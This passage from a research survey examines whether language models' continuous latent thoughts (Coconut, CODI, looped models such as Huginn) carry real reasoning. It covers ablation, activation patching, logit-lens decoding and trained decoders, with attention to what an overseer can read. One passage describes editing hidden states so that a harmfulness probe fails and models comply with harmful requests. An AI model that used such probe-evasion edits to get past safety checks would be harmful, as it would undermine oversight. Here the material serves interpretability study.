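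Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that allowing more thoughts did not make the model noticeably more confident in its answer. The probability of the final answer stayed near 1 on both logic datasets, however many thoughts they allowed. Replacing every thought with the average for its position changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.2 percentage points. Aswal and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 models and also found that thoughts made little difference on ProsQA. Without thoughts, Coconut's accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI's stayed at 80.0%.

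These results suggest that the narrowing probabilities Hao and colleagues interpreted as search may instead reflect the model's growing confidence in an answer it chose while reading the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the leading candidate is already the model's final answer.

### One model, three ways of answering

If Coconut doesn't need its continuous thoughts on ProsQA, something else must explain its high score. GPT-2 scores 98.0% with Coconut and 76.0% when trained only to answer immediately. But the Coconut model was also trained on written reasoning steps in its early stages, which the other model never was, and in this comparison it trained for 50 passes over the data, compared with 25 for the other model.

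Dilgren and Wiegreffe separated the two influences with a control that Cywiński and colleagues had introduced in 2025. They trained a single model to answer at once, to write a chain of thought, and to use continuous thoughts, with a loss that adds the errors from all three:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{latent}} + \beta L_{\text{written}} + \gamma L_{\text{direct}}.$$

All three weights are set to 1, and the CODI versions keep CODI's usual tying term. At test time, control tokens after the question select the mode. The three modes share the same parameters and training data, so any difference in accuracy must come from what the model does between the question and the answer.

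| Latent method | Base model | ProsQA: at once / written / latent | GSM8k-Aug: at once / written / latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 | 94.2 / 88.2 / 94.2% | 22.4 / 41.3 / 22.1% |
| Coconut | Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 / 98.4 / 99.8% | 29.2 / 59.4 / 30.1% |
| CODI | GPT-2 | 79.8 / 72.6 / 80.0% | 27.8 / 37.2 / 33.7% |
| CODI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.8 / 94.8 / 96.4% | 36.1 / 53.6 / 33.7% |

On ProsQA, Coconut's advantage over answering immediately fell to zero with both base models. With GPT-2, the latent score dropped only slightly, from 98.0% to 94.2%, while the score for answering immediately rose from 76.0% to 94.2%. Training on the reasoning steps evidently helps the network solve the puzzle in a single pass at test time.

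The control also trains the network to manage without thoughts, which may teach it to ignore them. This probably happened on arithmetic. GPT-2 Coconut scored 33.1% on GSM8k-Aug when trained on its own, but only 22.1% as one of three modes, so the missing advantage there is weak evidence about ordinary Coconut. The objection matters less for ProsQA, because ordinary Coconut can also do without its thoughts on that task. Studies disagree about the Llama CODI model on arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent reasoning was 2.4 points worse than answering at once, whereas Cywiński and colleagues had found it almost 5 points better.

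### Arithmetic

When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from their arithmetic models, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. Pause-as-thought, which has the same staged training but doesn't feed hidden states back, fell only from 26.4% to 21.4%. With its thoughts in place, Coconut was 9 points ahead of pause-as-thought on arithmetic and less than 3 points ahead on ProsQA. Feeding hidden states back therefore seems to help on arithmetic in a way that staged training alone does not.

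Removing the thoughts exaggerates their contribution. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, GPT-2 trained to answer at once solves 16.8% of the problems, more than twice as many as Coconut solves without its thoughts. Coconut has learned to spread its computation over several positions, so removing them makes it less accurate than a model that never had them. For the Llama models, replacing the thoughts with averages gives a fairer comparison. Coconut falls by 5.8 points to about 30%, and CODI falls by 25.0 points to about 31%. Llama trained to answer at once scores 30.1%, so for this base model the problem-specific content of the thoughts accounts for nearly all of the gain over answering at once.

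In Aswal and colleagues' comparison, one Coconut variant did better without its continuous thoughts, improving from 30.8% to 39.1%. Its training jumped to a different stage with a probability of 0.3, and those stages presumably included the first, in which the model writes out its full reasoning. Without continuous thoughts, the variant may have gone back to writing out its reasoning, since 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model with a written chain. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of reasoning and did not measure what happens without reasoning. The model's output would show whether this happened.

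Larger models seem to depend on their thoughts less, at least with Coconut. GPT-2 Coconut needed 69.0% of its thoughts on GSM8k-Aug, while Llama Coconut needed 22.5%. Replacing the thoughts with average ones lowered GPT-2 Coconut's score by 26.0 points and Llama Coconut's by 5.8. Li and colleagues also found that zeroing a thought changed fewer answers in stronger base models. CODI fits this pattern less well, since using average thoughts lowered the score by 25.0 points for its Llama version and 31.5 for its GPT-2 version.

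### Which thoughts matter most

Li and colleagues zeroed one thought at a time in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-4B. Their measure, the flip rate, is the share of problems on which the final answer changes:

$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\tilde{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the normal answer to problem $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i^{(t)}$ is the answer after the experimenter zeroes thought $t$. Flips from wrong to right count as much as flips from right to wrong. On GSM8K, the original school arithmetic test, several models had flip rates of 10–20% or more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rates were mostly below 10%. Thoughts in the middle of the sequence often mattered more than those at either end.

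The flip rate from zeroing a single thought tends to understate how much the model depends on all six. Later thoughts can still attend to the question and to earlier thoughts, so the model can rebuild some of what it lost.

Li and colleagues also stopped the models early and counted a problem as solved by step $k$ if the model had answered correctly at any stopping point up to $k$. On CommonsenseQA this total levelled off within a few thoughts, while on GSM8K it often kept rising until the sixth. However, the total can never fall, because a model that finds the right answer at the second thought and loses it at the third still gets credit. Answers that merely fluctuate would therefore raise the total too. The count also starts at the first thought and leaves out the problems that the model could solve with none.

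To find where the effects go, the experimenters zeroed thought $t$, stopped the model at a later thought $s$, and measured how far its predictions for the correct answer had shifted:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{edited at } t}\big)\Big].$$

In written chains, at least 60% of the total influence passed between neighbouring steps. In latent chains, much more of it skipped steps, and in Coconut it often ran directly from an early thought to the last one. Li and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning does not proceed like a chain in which each step passes its result to the next. The comparison is uneven, though, because a latent step is one complete vector, while for a written step they edited only the hidden state at its final token.

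Chang and colleagues cut the sequence of thoughts short at different points in Coconut and CODI models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Removing every thought changed 10.7% of the answers, and keeping only the first changed 8.7%. They interpret the difference as evidence that early thoughts are critical "causal hubs", but nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without any thoughts, and keeping the first prevented only about a fifth of the changes. In a model with six thoughts, each would account for about a sixth if they all mattered equally. These figures therefore don't show that the first thought has a special role, and they fit poorly with the mid-sequence peaks that Li and colleagues observed.

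A model's answer might also be settled before the thoughts end. Li and colleagues selected yes/no questions from StrategyQA, a general-knowledge test, that received both answers across repeated runs. When they scored "yes" and "no" directly after each thought, one answer dominated from early on, while a probe on the thoughts assigned substantial probability to both until the last step. They infer that the thoughts keep the losing answer available after the output has started to favour the other. But a probe that can't predict the outcome would also assign substantial probability to both answers, so its uncertainty may not reflect uncertainty in the model.

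### Thoughts from another problem

Swapping thoughts between questions tests whether the model follows their content. Zhang and colleagues trained four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five Coconut thoughts, then swapped the thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The swaps changed 8–23% of the answers, and accuracy moved by at most 3.4 points. When the researchers swapped written chains of thought instead, 53–75% of the answers changed and accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points.

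They conclude that models treat written text as real reasoning and largely ignore latent thoughts. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because they fine-tuned the models on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found thoughts to be unnecessary, and then tested them on MMLU. The latent thoughts had not been trained on MMLU, so they were unlikely to contain anything useful about its questions. A written chain from another question can also state that question's answer explicitly, which gives the model something definite to copy.

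Chang and colleagues transplanted whole latent sequences between problems and changed even fewer answers (2.5%, compared with 95.0% for written chains). They still interpret the transplants as transferring a reasoning plan, because 48.3% moved the model toward the donor problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written chains. But so few answers changed that any plan the thoughts transferred had little effect on the outcome. If the score counts small movements in either direction, random movement would also produce a value near half.

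Aswal and colleagues got a very different result on arithmetic using activation patching on GPT-2 models, one layer at a time. Copying in a single thought from another problem moved the output slightly towards that problem's answer. Copying all six moved it a long way, and further than copying the hidden states of the entire question did, in both Coconut and CODI. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had no measurable effect, while copying the question's hidden states had a strong effect on the output.

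Removing a model's continuous thoughts isn't enough to show how much it uses them. Without thoughts, CODI still solves 25.6% of the arithmetic problems from the question alone. But when thoughts are present and conflict with the question, its output follows the thoughts.

### Steering

A thought can have the power to change an answer without normally using it. Aswal and colleagues looked for this power by calculating which small changes to each thought would most affect the model's error. From these gradients they found a small set of directions $B_t$ that accounted for 95% of the sensitivity. They then rescaled the part of the thought that lies along those directions:

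$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + (\alpha - 1)\, B_t B_t^{\top} h_t.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes the sensitive part, and values above 1 amplify it, up to a hundredfold. A control applied the same scaling to an equal number of random directions. On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive part reduced every model's accuracy, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive part had no effect, but strongly amplifying it changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did.

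Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. The arithmetic results support this well. The evidence on ProsQA is weaker, because the experiment enlarged a component to many times its usual size, far outside anything the model learned to handle. The experiment shows that Coconut's thoughts can affect its answers, but not that ordinary thoughts do.

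Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer their four chat models away from a concept, harmfulness, rather than towards an answer. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the models' hidden states, then made the smallest edit that would stop the probe from recognising one. The edit succeeded if the model then complied with the request, as judged by GPT-4o. Editing the thoughts succeeded in 0–10% of cases, compared with 12–58% for written reasoning. In a similar test, which tried to give the models a cheerful personality, the success rate after editing was 4–18% for thoughts and 47–100% for written reasoning. These experiments have the same weakness as the swaps, because the thoughts came from training on logic puzzles. Harmfulness and personality are also not steps in a calculation, and a written chain can have many more positions to edit than the five thoughts.

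Chang and colleagues had more success with small edits to an early thought. Rotating it towards a vector associated with the desired answer changed 21.5% of answers, and a single gradient step changed 24.1%. Both figures are about double the 10.7% that changed when they removed every thought. A model can evidently respond to a thought that strongly favors an answer, even if it didn't need the original thought.

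They also used such edits to improve accuracy without retraining. Their five methods included moving thoughts closer to the hidden states of written steps, rotating an early thought using a similar solved example, and pulling thoughts towards word embeddings. They tried each method with Coconut and CODI on three base models and four benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all 120 combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain, from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K, is about 24 more correct answers on 1,319 problems.

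Such consistent gains are unlikely to be chance, provided that the strength of each edit was tuned on other problems, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about reasoning. The gradient method, as Chang and colleagues describe it, raises the likelihood of the correct answer, which nobody would know in advance for a new question. The other methods don't need the correct answer, but a slight improvement after an edit shows only that the thoughts have some influence, not that they contain the steps of a solution.

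### Do thoughts resemble written steps?

Chang and colleagues base their claim that thoughts encode reasoning faithfully on a comparison with written chains. They took the hidden state at the end of each written step, averaged the thoughts that roughly corresponded to it, and compared the two sets of vectors across many problems. Their first measure was linear centred kernel alignment, which is high when the two sets place the same problems near each other:

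$$\text{CKA}(Z, C) = \frac{\lVert Z^{\top} C \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z^{\top} Z \rVert_F \, \lVert C^{\top} C \rVert_F}.$$

The rows of $Z$ are the averaged thoughts, the rows of $C$ are the hidden states of the written steps, and both are centred on zero. Chang and colleagues report that the two align strongly. They also trained a linear map to predict the written-step state from the thought. The map's output had a cosine similarity to the written-step state 0.61 higher than that of the unchanged thought. When they applied the logit lens to the averaged thoughts, the top word matched the written step 38% of the time.

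The thoughts therefore have something in common with the written steps, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this is specific to the individual problem. States at the end of a written step may all share features that mark the end of a step, and a map that learned only those features would also improve on the unmapped thought. Predicting the average written-step state every time would have been a tougher baseline. A comparison with models without latent recurrence would also have helped, because Aswal and colleagues found that such models can reproduce patterns that others had credited to latent reasoning.

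In a related test, Chang and colleagues trained a function to assign each successive thought a lower "energy" than the one before, and it ordered 99.0% of the sequences correctly. They describe this as a descent towards the solution. But the function could order the thoughts correctly just by detecting each one's position in the sequence, and thoughts at different positions may differ for reasons unrelated to progress.

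### Shortcuts learned in training

Zhang and colleagues suspect that latent training leads models to exploit accidental patterns in the data. They altered the answer options in MMLU questions so that C was correct about 75% of the time, trained Llama 3 8B on these questions with Coconut, and tested it on questions with evenly distributed answers. When the model answered wrongly, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original data.

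They also used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. Before each training question they placed a passage, written by GPT-4o, that was full of information about the correct answer but didn't state it outright. The model trained this way scored nearly 100% when test questions had such a passage, 13% when they had none, and close to 0% when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

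These experiments show that Coconut training doesn't prevent shortcuts, but they don't show that latent thoughts encourage them. Any network may learn to rely on a cue that predicts the answer so well, and the experiments compared Coconut on altered data with Coconut on unaltered data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of wrong answers that followed the misleading passage rose from 20% after the first pass through the training data, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But by then the model had also trained on the cue for twice as long. Training a model on written reasoning alone for the same number of passes would separate the two explanations.

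### How far the results conflict

Differences between tasks explain most of the disagreement. Aswal and colleagues found further support for this without removing any thoughts, by trying to predict each thought from the ones before it. On ProsQA, for both Coconut and CODI, copying the previous thought predicted the next one as well as any fitted model did, so the thoughts barely changed after the first. On arithmetic, where the answers depend on the thoughts, copying failed and fitted models did better, so the thoughts do develop from step to step.

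The description of thoughts as placeholders therefore fits fine-tuned models on logic puzzles, and probably the models that Zhang and colleagues moved from PrOntoQA to other tasks. It doesn't fit small models on arithmetic, which lose much of their accuracy without thoughts and follow thoughts copied from another problem. The transplant results still conflict. Copied thoughts had a strong effect in Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 models and almost none in Chang and colleagues' models, which are at least 24 times larger. Size may explain this, since stronger models can do more of the computation while reading the question, but the two groups also copied different things. Aswal and colleagues replaced hidden states inside the network, and Chang and colleagues replaced the thought vectors that serve as its inputs.

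Training a model to depend more heavily on its thoughts would not resolve the dispute over faithfulness because, as Aswal and colleagues caution, stronger dependence doesn't make the thoughts a faithful record of reasoning. A model could rely completely on a vector that contains a shortcut, and every removal test would then show that the vector is essential.

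## Can the reasoning steps be read from continuous thoughts?

Many reasoning steps can be read from continuous thoughts, at least in school arithmetic, which is also where Coconut and CODI depend on those thoughts. The logit lens often shows the results of intermediate steps among the top words, usually in the order a written solution would need them. However, the signs +, −, × and ÷ rarely appear, some intermediate results are missing for longer solutions, and models without fed-back thoughts show similar patterns.

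### Intermediate results at fixed positions

Hao and colleagues used the logit lens to read reasoning steps from one Coconut thought in a single arithmetic problem. Shen and colleagues later did case studies of CODI, which, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, covered problems that the model answered correctly. In these studies, a step's result could appear among a thought's top five words, and the step's operands among the ten input tokens the thought attended to most.

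Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Cywiński and colleagues studied a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B and found that its third and fifth thoughts hold the two intermediate results of a three-step problem. Suppose a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits another 2. The steps are 3+5=8, 8×2=16 and 8+16=24. The logit lens shows 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth. The final result, 24, does not appear, probably because CODI's training leaves the last step out of the written chain of thought.

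Activation patching showed that the model uses these numbers. Replacing the third or fifth thought with an average from other problems left accuracy unchanged if those problems had the same intermediate value, and lowered it if they had a different one. Neither replacement made a difference at the other positions. When the fifth thought carried a new value, the model gave the answer implied by that value much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often, because the question still implied the original answer.

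Another test removed the numbers from the question by averaging the question's hidden states over many versions of the same problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the model's thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, so those values account for most of the thoughts' contribution.

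The remaining thoughts were harder to interpret. Most of their top words had low probabilities and no clear meaning, and replacing the last two thoughts with random vectors did not lower accuracy. The test problems also came from 20 templates, and all of them needed exactly two intermediate results. A model may well store results at fixed positions when every problem has the same structure, but do something less regular when the structure varies.

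### Storing and computing in turn

*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal et al., 2025) proposes that CODI's even-numbered thoughts store numbers and its odd-numbered thoughts calculate with them. The evidence comes partly from attention patterns and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features. Disturbing the numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps. When the experimenters forced the model to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

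Informal replications found a similar pattern. In *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, intermediate results appeared most often at thoughts 2 and 4 (probably the third and fifth, counting from zero). *Latent reasoning sprint 4* reduced the hidden states to their two main directions of variation and found that even and odd steps separated clearly. But *Latent reasoning sprint 2* also detected final answers at steps 2 and 4, so those thoughts may hold more than intermediate results. It also found the word "Therefore" specifically after step 3, and that word has no obvious arithmetic meaning.

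The pattern does not hold in every model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw something like it in CODI on GPT-2. In CODI on Llama, some thoughts calculated and others did not, but they did not clearly alternate. Coconut did not show the pattern at all. In Carmen's puzzle, for example, Coconut's results appear at the second and fifth thoughts, three positions apart.

Aswal and colleagues did find alternation in Coconut, though its strength and timing differed from CODI's. They also found it in a GPT-2 model trained only on written chains, so CODI's training can't be the sole cause. They suggest that fine-tuning on written reasoning or the measurement itself might produce the pattern. Written equations also alternate between inputs and results, so a model trained on them could learn the same pattern. In *neverix's shortform*, neverix argues that the attention evidence, the match between a thought's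 most-attended tokens and the inputs to its calculation, must be specific to simple arithmetic.

### Checking for a known solution

Case studies can't show how often a complete solution is present, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search algorithm called backtracking to measure this on 1,194 test problems from GSM8k-Aug. The algorithm takes the top ten words at each thought and works backwards from the answer through a known correct solution. It requires each step's inputs to appear before the step's result.

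Carmen's solution is 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. The GPT-2 Coconut model answers 70, so the search looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions. It finds 40 as the top word of the fifth thought and 30 as the top word of the second. For 40, it then looks for 5 and 8 before the fifth thought and finds both near the top of the fourth. For 30, it looks for 10 and 3 before the second thought and finds both near the top of the first. Every number is in place, so the solution counts as found.

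The search ignores arithmetic signs because the models rarely put them among the top words. It can also be made more lenient by accepting other valid solutions to the same problem (there are typically about five), or by taking a step's inputs directly from the question, so that they don't have to appear in a thought. The table gives the share of correctly answered problems for which the search found a solution.

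| What the search accepts | Coconut on GPT-2 | Coconut on Llama, CODI on both |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution, with every number in the thoughts | 54% | – |
| Any known solution, with every number in the thoughts | 65% | 8–17% |
| Any known solution, with inputs from the question allowed | 93% | 65–71% |

The gap between the last two rows is large for the other models because their thoughts usually contain the results of steps but not the numbers copied from the question. For a problem about yogurt prices, CODI's thoughts showed the intermediate results 60 and 15 but none of the question's numbers. For the problem about Carmen, the lenient search would need to find only 30 and 40 in the thoughts. The 93% therefore shows that intermediate results are present in the right order, but it is weaker evidence of how the model obtained them.

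As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five random solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. The best of the five was found only 2–8% of the time, so the top ten words are not varied enough to fit just any solution. But this control is rather easy to pass. A solution from another problem usually has a different final answer and uses numbers that are not in the question, so the search can miss it regardless of what the thoughts contain. A harder control would use wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers.

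The search also found correct solutions in 24–36% of the problems that the models answered wrongly. In one of these, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the task is to find how much she had at the start. Coconut's thoughts contain 40, but the model answers 140, as though it had added the allowance instead of subtracting it. The right answer, 60, appears lower in the list at the answer position. The decoded numbers fit both calculations, and only the ranking shows which result the model scored higher.

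Longer solutions were harder to find. Under the lenient criteria, the success rate for Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, and the rate for CODI on GPT-2 fell from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited capacity for long reasoning. Coconut's training gave it six thoughts, two per step, so it would have to compress any solution longer than three steps.

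The search method may also explain some of the failed searches. In one problem, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 and then adds 46 to the result. Coconut appears to have added all three at once, which is valid but wasn't on the list of known solutions. Other searches failed because the logit lens shows only single tokens and the model seems to have represented 30% as 30, where the reference solution has 30/100. Such mismatches are more likely in longer solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their percentages as a lower bound.

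### Decoding without a known solution

An overseer who wants to know how a model reached an answer usually has no reference solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe designed a second algorithm, forward chaining, for this case. It has three stages:

1. For each thought, take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. List every combination of available numbers that produces it, using the question's numbers, earlier results and numbers decoded from a nearby earlier thought.
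2. Change one of the step's inputs in the question, run the model again, and see whether the decoded result changes as the proposed step predicts. Do this three times with different edits.
3. Start from the step that gives the final answer and trace back through the steps that supplied its inputs.

In Carmen's puzzle, the second thought gives 30. This could come from 10×3, the time spent on crosswords, or from 5×8−10, which makes no sense as part of a solution. Changing the time per crossword from 10 minutes to 11 would distinguish the two, because the thought should then give 33 under the first calculation and 29 under the second. The 40 in the fifth thought can be tested the same way, and 30+40 then completes the solution.

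Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the algorithm on 460 problems whose numbers are all different and each fit in a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three tests. The share fell to 84% when each step had to pass two tests, and to 67% when each had to pass all three.

The strictest figure is the most informative, because an incorrect step can easily pass one test. In one example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and a thought shows 17. The algorithm tests both 22−5 and 5+22−10 as possible sources of that number. When the question is edited to give Ali 23 medals, the thought shows 18, as both calculations predict, so the incorrect 5+22−10 passes. It fails the other two tests, while 22−5 passes all three. The strict criterion can also reject a correct reading, because a model may solve an edited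 question differently or make a mistake in it.

The share of verified solutions was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. The model often seems to skip a step when it gets a problem wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore suggest that readability could help predict whether an answer is correct. The method worked about equally well for CODI on both base models, but much worse for Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2.

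Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that neither algorithm proves that the model uses the solution the algorithm finds. Backtracking only reads the thoughts, and forward chaining edits the question rather than the thoughts. If an edit to the question changes 30 to 33 in a thought, that thought reflects the crossword calculation, but the model might still get its answer another way. The patching experiments on CODI provide the missing causal evidence, but only for problems with a fixed structure.

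### What comparison models also show

Even when the model uses a number found in its thoughts, feeding those thoughts back may not be the reason the number is there. Aswal and colleagues counted how often the decoded words at each thought matched any intermediate result in the reference solution. Pause-as-thought, which has no feedback, had more matches overall than CODI. GPT-2 without fine-tuning had almost none.

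On the stricter test, which pairs each thought with the written step of the same number, every model did much worse at later steps. This is evidence against the thoughts encoding one step each, in order, but the training of Coconut and CODI did little to encourage that pattern.

The decoded numbers may still be meaningful, because even a filler position can hold a real intermediate result. The network computes at that position, and later positions can attend to it. But the comparison shows that we can't infer from the numbers alone that feedback produced them. Aswal and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat thoughts as hidden computation rather than hidden explanation.

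### Chains that allow only one order

School arithmetic often allows several solutions, so it can be hard to tell whether a missing step was skipped or replaced. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task with only one sequence of steps. The model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{n+1}$ and must compute

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

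"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6×9+1=55, which becomes 5, and the second gives 5×4+1=21. The 5 is the only intermediate value, and the model needs it to reach 21. The main model had three layers and six continuous thoughts.

On this two-step version, the logit lens showed the intermediate value in all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. Probes could not recover the last input (4 in the example) from the thoughts, but they could recover it from the answer position, which attended directly to that input in the question. The model therefore computed the intermediate value in its thoughts and combined it with the last input only when it was about to answer.

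Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the thoughts or the markers around them, and accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. When they let it attend to one position at a time, the second thought alone restored accuracy to 97%, while the sixth restored it only to 28%.

Swapping hidden states at the first thought between problems with the same last input but different intermediate values changed the answer to that of the other problem in 80.1% of cases. Swapping at the second thought did so in 71.5% of cases, and at the fifth in only 0.5%, although the intermediate value could still be decoded there. The later thoughts seem to hold copies of the value that the model hardly needs while the earlier ones are available, so accurately decoding a late thought can reveal little about what determined the answer.

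With three steps, both intermediate values appeared in most training runs, the first early in the thoughts and the second near the end. Some models showed only the second. With four to 31 steps, only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, could be decoded reliably. Giving the 31-step model up to 20 thoughts, or making it larger, did not make the earlier values reliably decodable.

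### Why prime moduli are harder

Accuracy depended heavily on the modulus, the number by which the model divides. The table shows accuracy for selected moduli, averaged over sequences of up to 32 numbers.

| Modulus | Factors | Written chain | Immediate answer | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | prime | 100.0% | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| 47 | prime | 90.9% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 46 | 2×23 | 93.6% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
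| 49 | 7×7 | 100.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| 50 | 2×5×5 | 100.0% | 25.8% | 44.0% |
| 45 | 3×3×5 | 100.0% | 39.9% | 67.1% |
| 48 | 2×2×2×2×3 | 100.0% | 45.6% | 91.1% |

Liang and Pan explain the difference by how much of the past each step erases. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so nothing later in the chain can depend on which of them came before. In general, multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ merges the possible values in groups of

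$$d = \gcd(x, m),$$

the greatest common divisor of the two numbers. If $m$ is prime, $d$ is 1 for every allowed input. Different values then always stay different, and the answer depends on the entire sequence.

If $m$ is not prime, a model can often ignore the early part of the sequence. The probability that a random input erases nothing is $u = \varphi(m)/(m-1)$, where $\varphi(m)$ counts the numbers below $m$ that share no factor with it. For a long sequence, the average number of steps since the last erasure is about $u/(1-u)$. Modulo 50, $u$ is 20/49 and the average is about 0.7 steps, so the model can do fairly well by relying mostly on the end of the sequence, where the decodable values are. This shortcut is unavailable with prime moduli, and there even the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded.

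Scores are also low for 46 and 49, so the split is not strictly between primes and other numbers. Modulo 46, nearly all the inputs that erase information are even, and these erase only whether the previous value was odd or even. The previous value's remainder after division by 23 is lost only when the input is 23, so the task is almost as hard as one with a prime modulus. Modulo 49, only 6 of the 48 possible inputs erase anything. Both cases fit the general explanation, which is based on how much information the inputs erase.

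Liang and Pan also tested the explanation on a task without modular arithmetic. They trained CODI to start from one of 50 states and apply a sequence of functions, each drawn from a fixed set of eight. On long chains, the model again kept only the last intermediate value if some of the functions mapped different states to the same state, and it kept no intermediate values if none of them did.

For short chains, CODI's thoughts can contain every step, but for longer ones they contain whatever helps most with the answer. Training does not reward the model for keeping every step in its thoughts. Learning to write out the steps seems to make it possible to decode the values that remain. When Liang and Pan removed the training term that ties CODI's thoughts to its written chain, the last intermediate value was still decodable, but it no longer was once they also stopped training the model to write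 chains. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise warn that their results may depend on training with written solutions.

### Describing thoughts in words

The logit lens gives a list of words that the researcher has to interpret, while a trained decoder could produce an explanation directly. Some methods include a decoder from the start. According to *INTACT* (2026), SIM-CoT supervises each latent step with an auxiliary decoder, and LaDiR uses a decoder to reconstruct readable steps from blocks of latent vectors. However, a decoder that has learned what solutions normally look like may fill in steps that the vectors don't contain.

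*Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes an attempt to add a decoder to an existing CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B trained on arithmetic. The idea came from activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Nobody has correct descriptions of continuous thoughts to train on, so the decoder learned substitute tasks: predicting the final answer from the thoughts, estimating how removing a step would affect the answer, and reconstructing the question from the thoughts and the answer.

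The resulting descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder might reply that it was thinking "72", where 72 was the final answer. The notes attribute this to the training tasks, all of which involved the final answer. This was a quick experiment with one small model, so it is weak evidence about what a better decoder could do. The thoughts did contain more than the decoder reported, since the same notes found that correct numbers and operations were much more likely under the logit lens than incorrect ones.

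A decoder that gives a plausible solution might also have worked it out itself instead of reading the model's steps from the thoughts. It could do this without seeing the question, because the thoughts can attend to the question and may carry enough of it for the decoder to solve. Training a decoder to reconstruct questions makes this easier. Comparing its descriptions with reference solutions would not reveal the problem, since a decoder that solved the question itself would also score well.

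The methods used with the logit lens suggest better checks. One is to train a second decoder on the question alone and measure how much better the first decoder does with the thoughts. Another is to replace Carmen's thoughts with those from a problem that reaches 70 differently, say by 7×10. If the decoder still describes 30+40, it is not reading the thoughts. Patching can then test whether changing the step the decoder describes also changes the answer.

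Wrong answers are particularly useful for testing whether a decoder reads the model's reasoning or solves the problem itself. In Bailey's problem, a decoder that had read the model's mistake should give 100+40=140, while one that reconstructed the question and solved it correctly would give 100−40=60.

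## How does the hidden state move from one loop to the next?

In most looped language models that researchers have examined, the hidden state soon settles, and further loops barely change it. The main exception is Ouro, whose state keeps drifting. In Huginn, the states of a few tokens circle or drift instead of settling. Researchers can measure these movements without decoding the state, but the movements alone don't show whether the model is reasoning, because a state can stop changing when a calculation is finished or when there was nothing to calculate.

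A hidden state that a further loop leaves unchanged is a fixed point. For Huginn, with core block $R$ and encoded prompt $e$, a fixed point is a state $s^*$ for which

$$s^* = R(e, s^*).$$

Trained models only come close to such a state, so researchers have to choose how small a change counts as none.

### Settling, orbiting and drifting

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops on a few example prompts, treated the last state as the approximate end point, and measured each earlier state's distance from it. The distance shrank at different rates for different tokens. In one prompt, an unsafe question, it shrank especially slowly for the word "wrong" in the key phrase and for the start of the model's reply. Three identical dots behaved differently from one another, so the rate depends on the context as well as the token. For "school", the distance rose and fell instead of shrinking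 steadily.

Huginn's developers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to see the shape of the paths that hidden states take from loop to loop. They computed these directions from the states of every token in a sequence, then plotted the paths of individual tokens along the first six. Each state contains 5,280 numbers, so the plots show only a small part of the movement.

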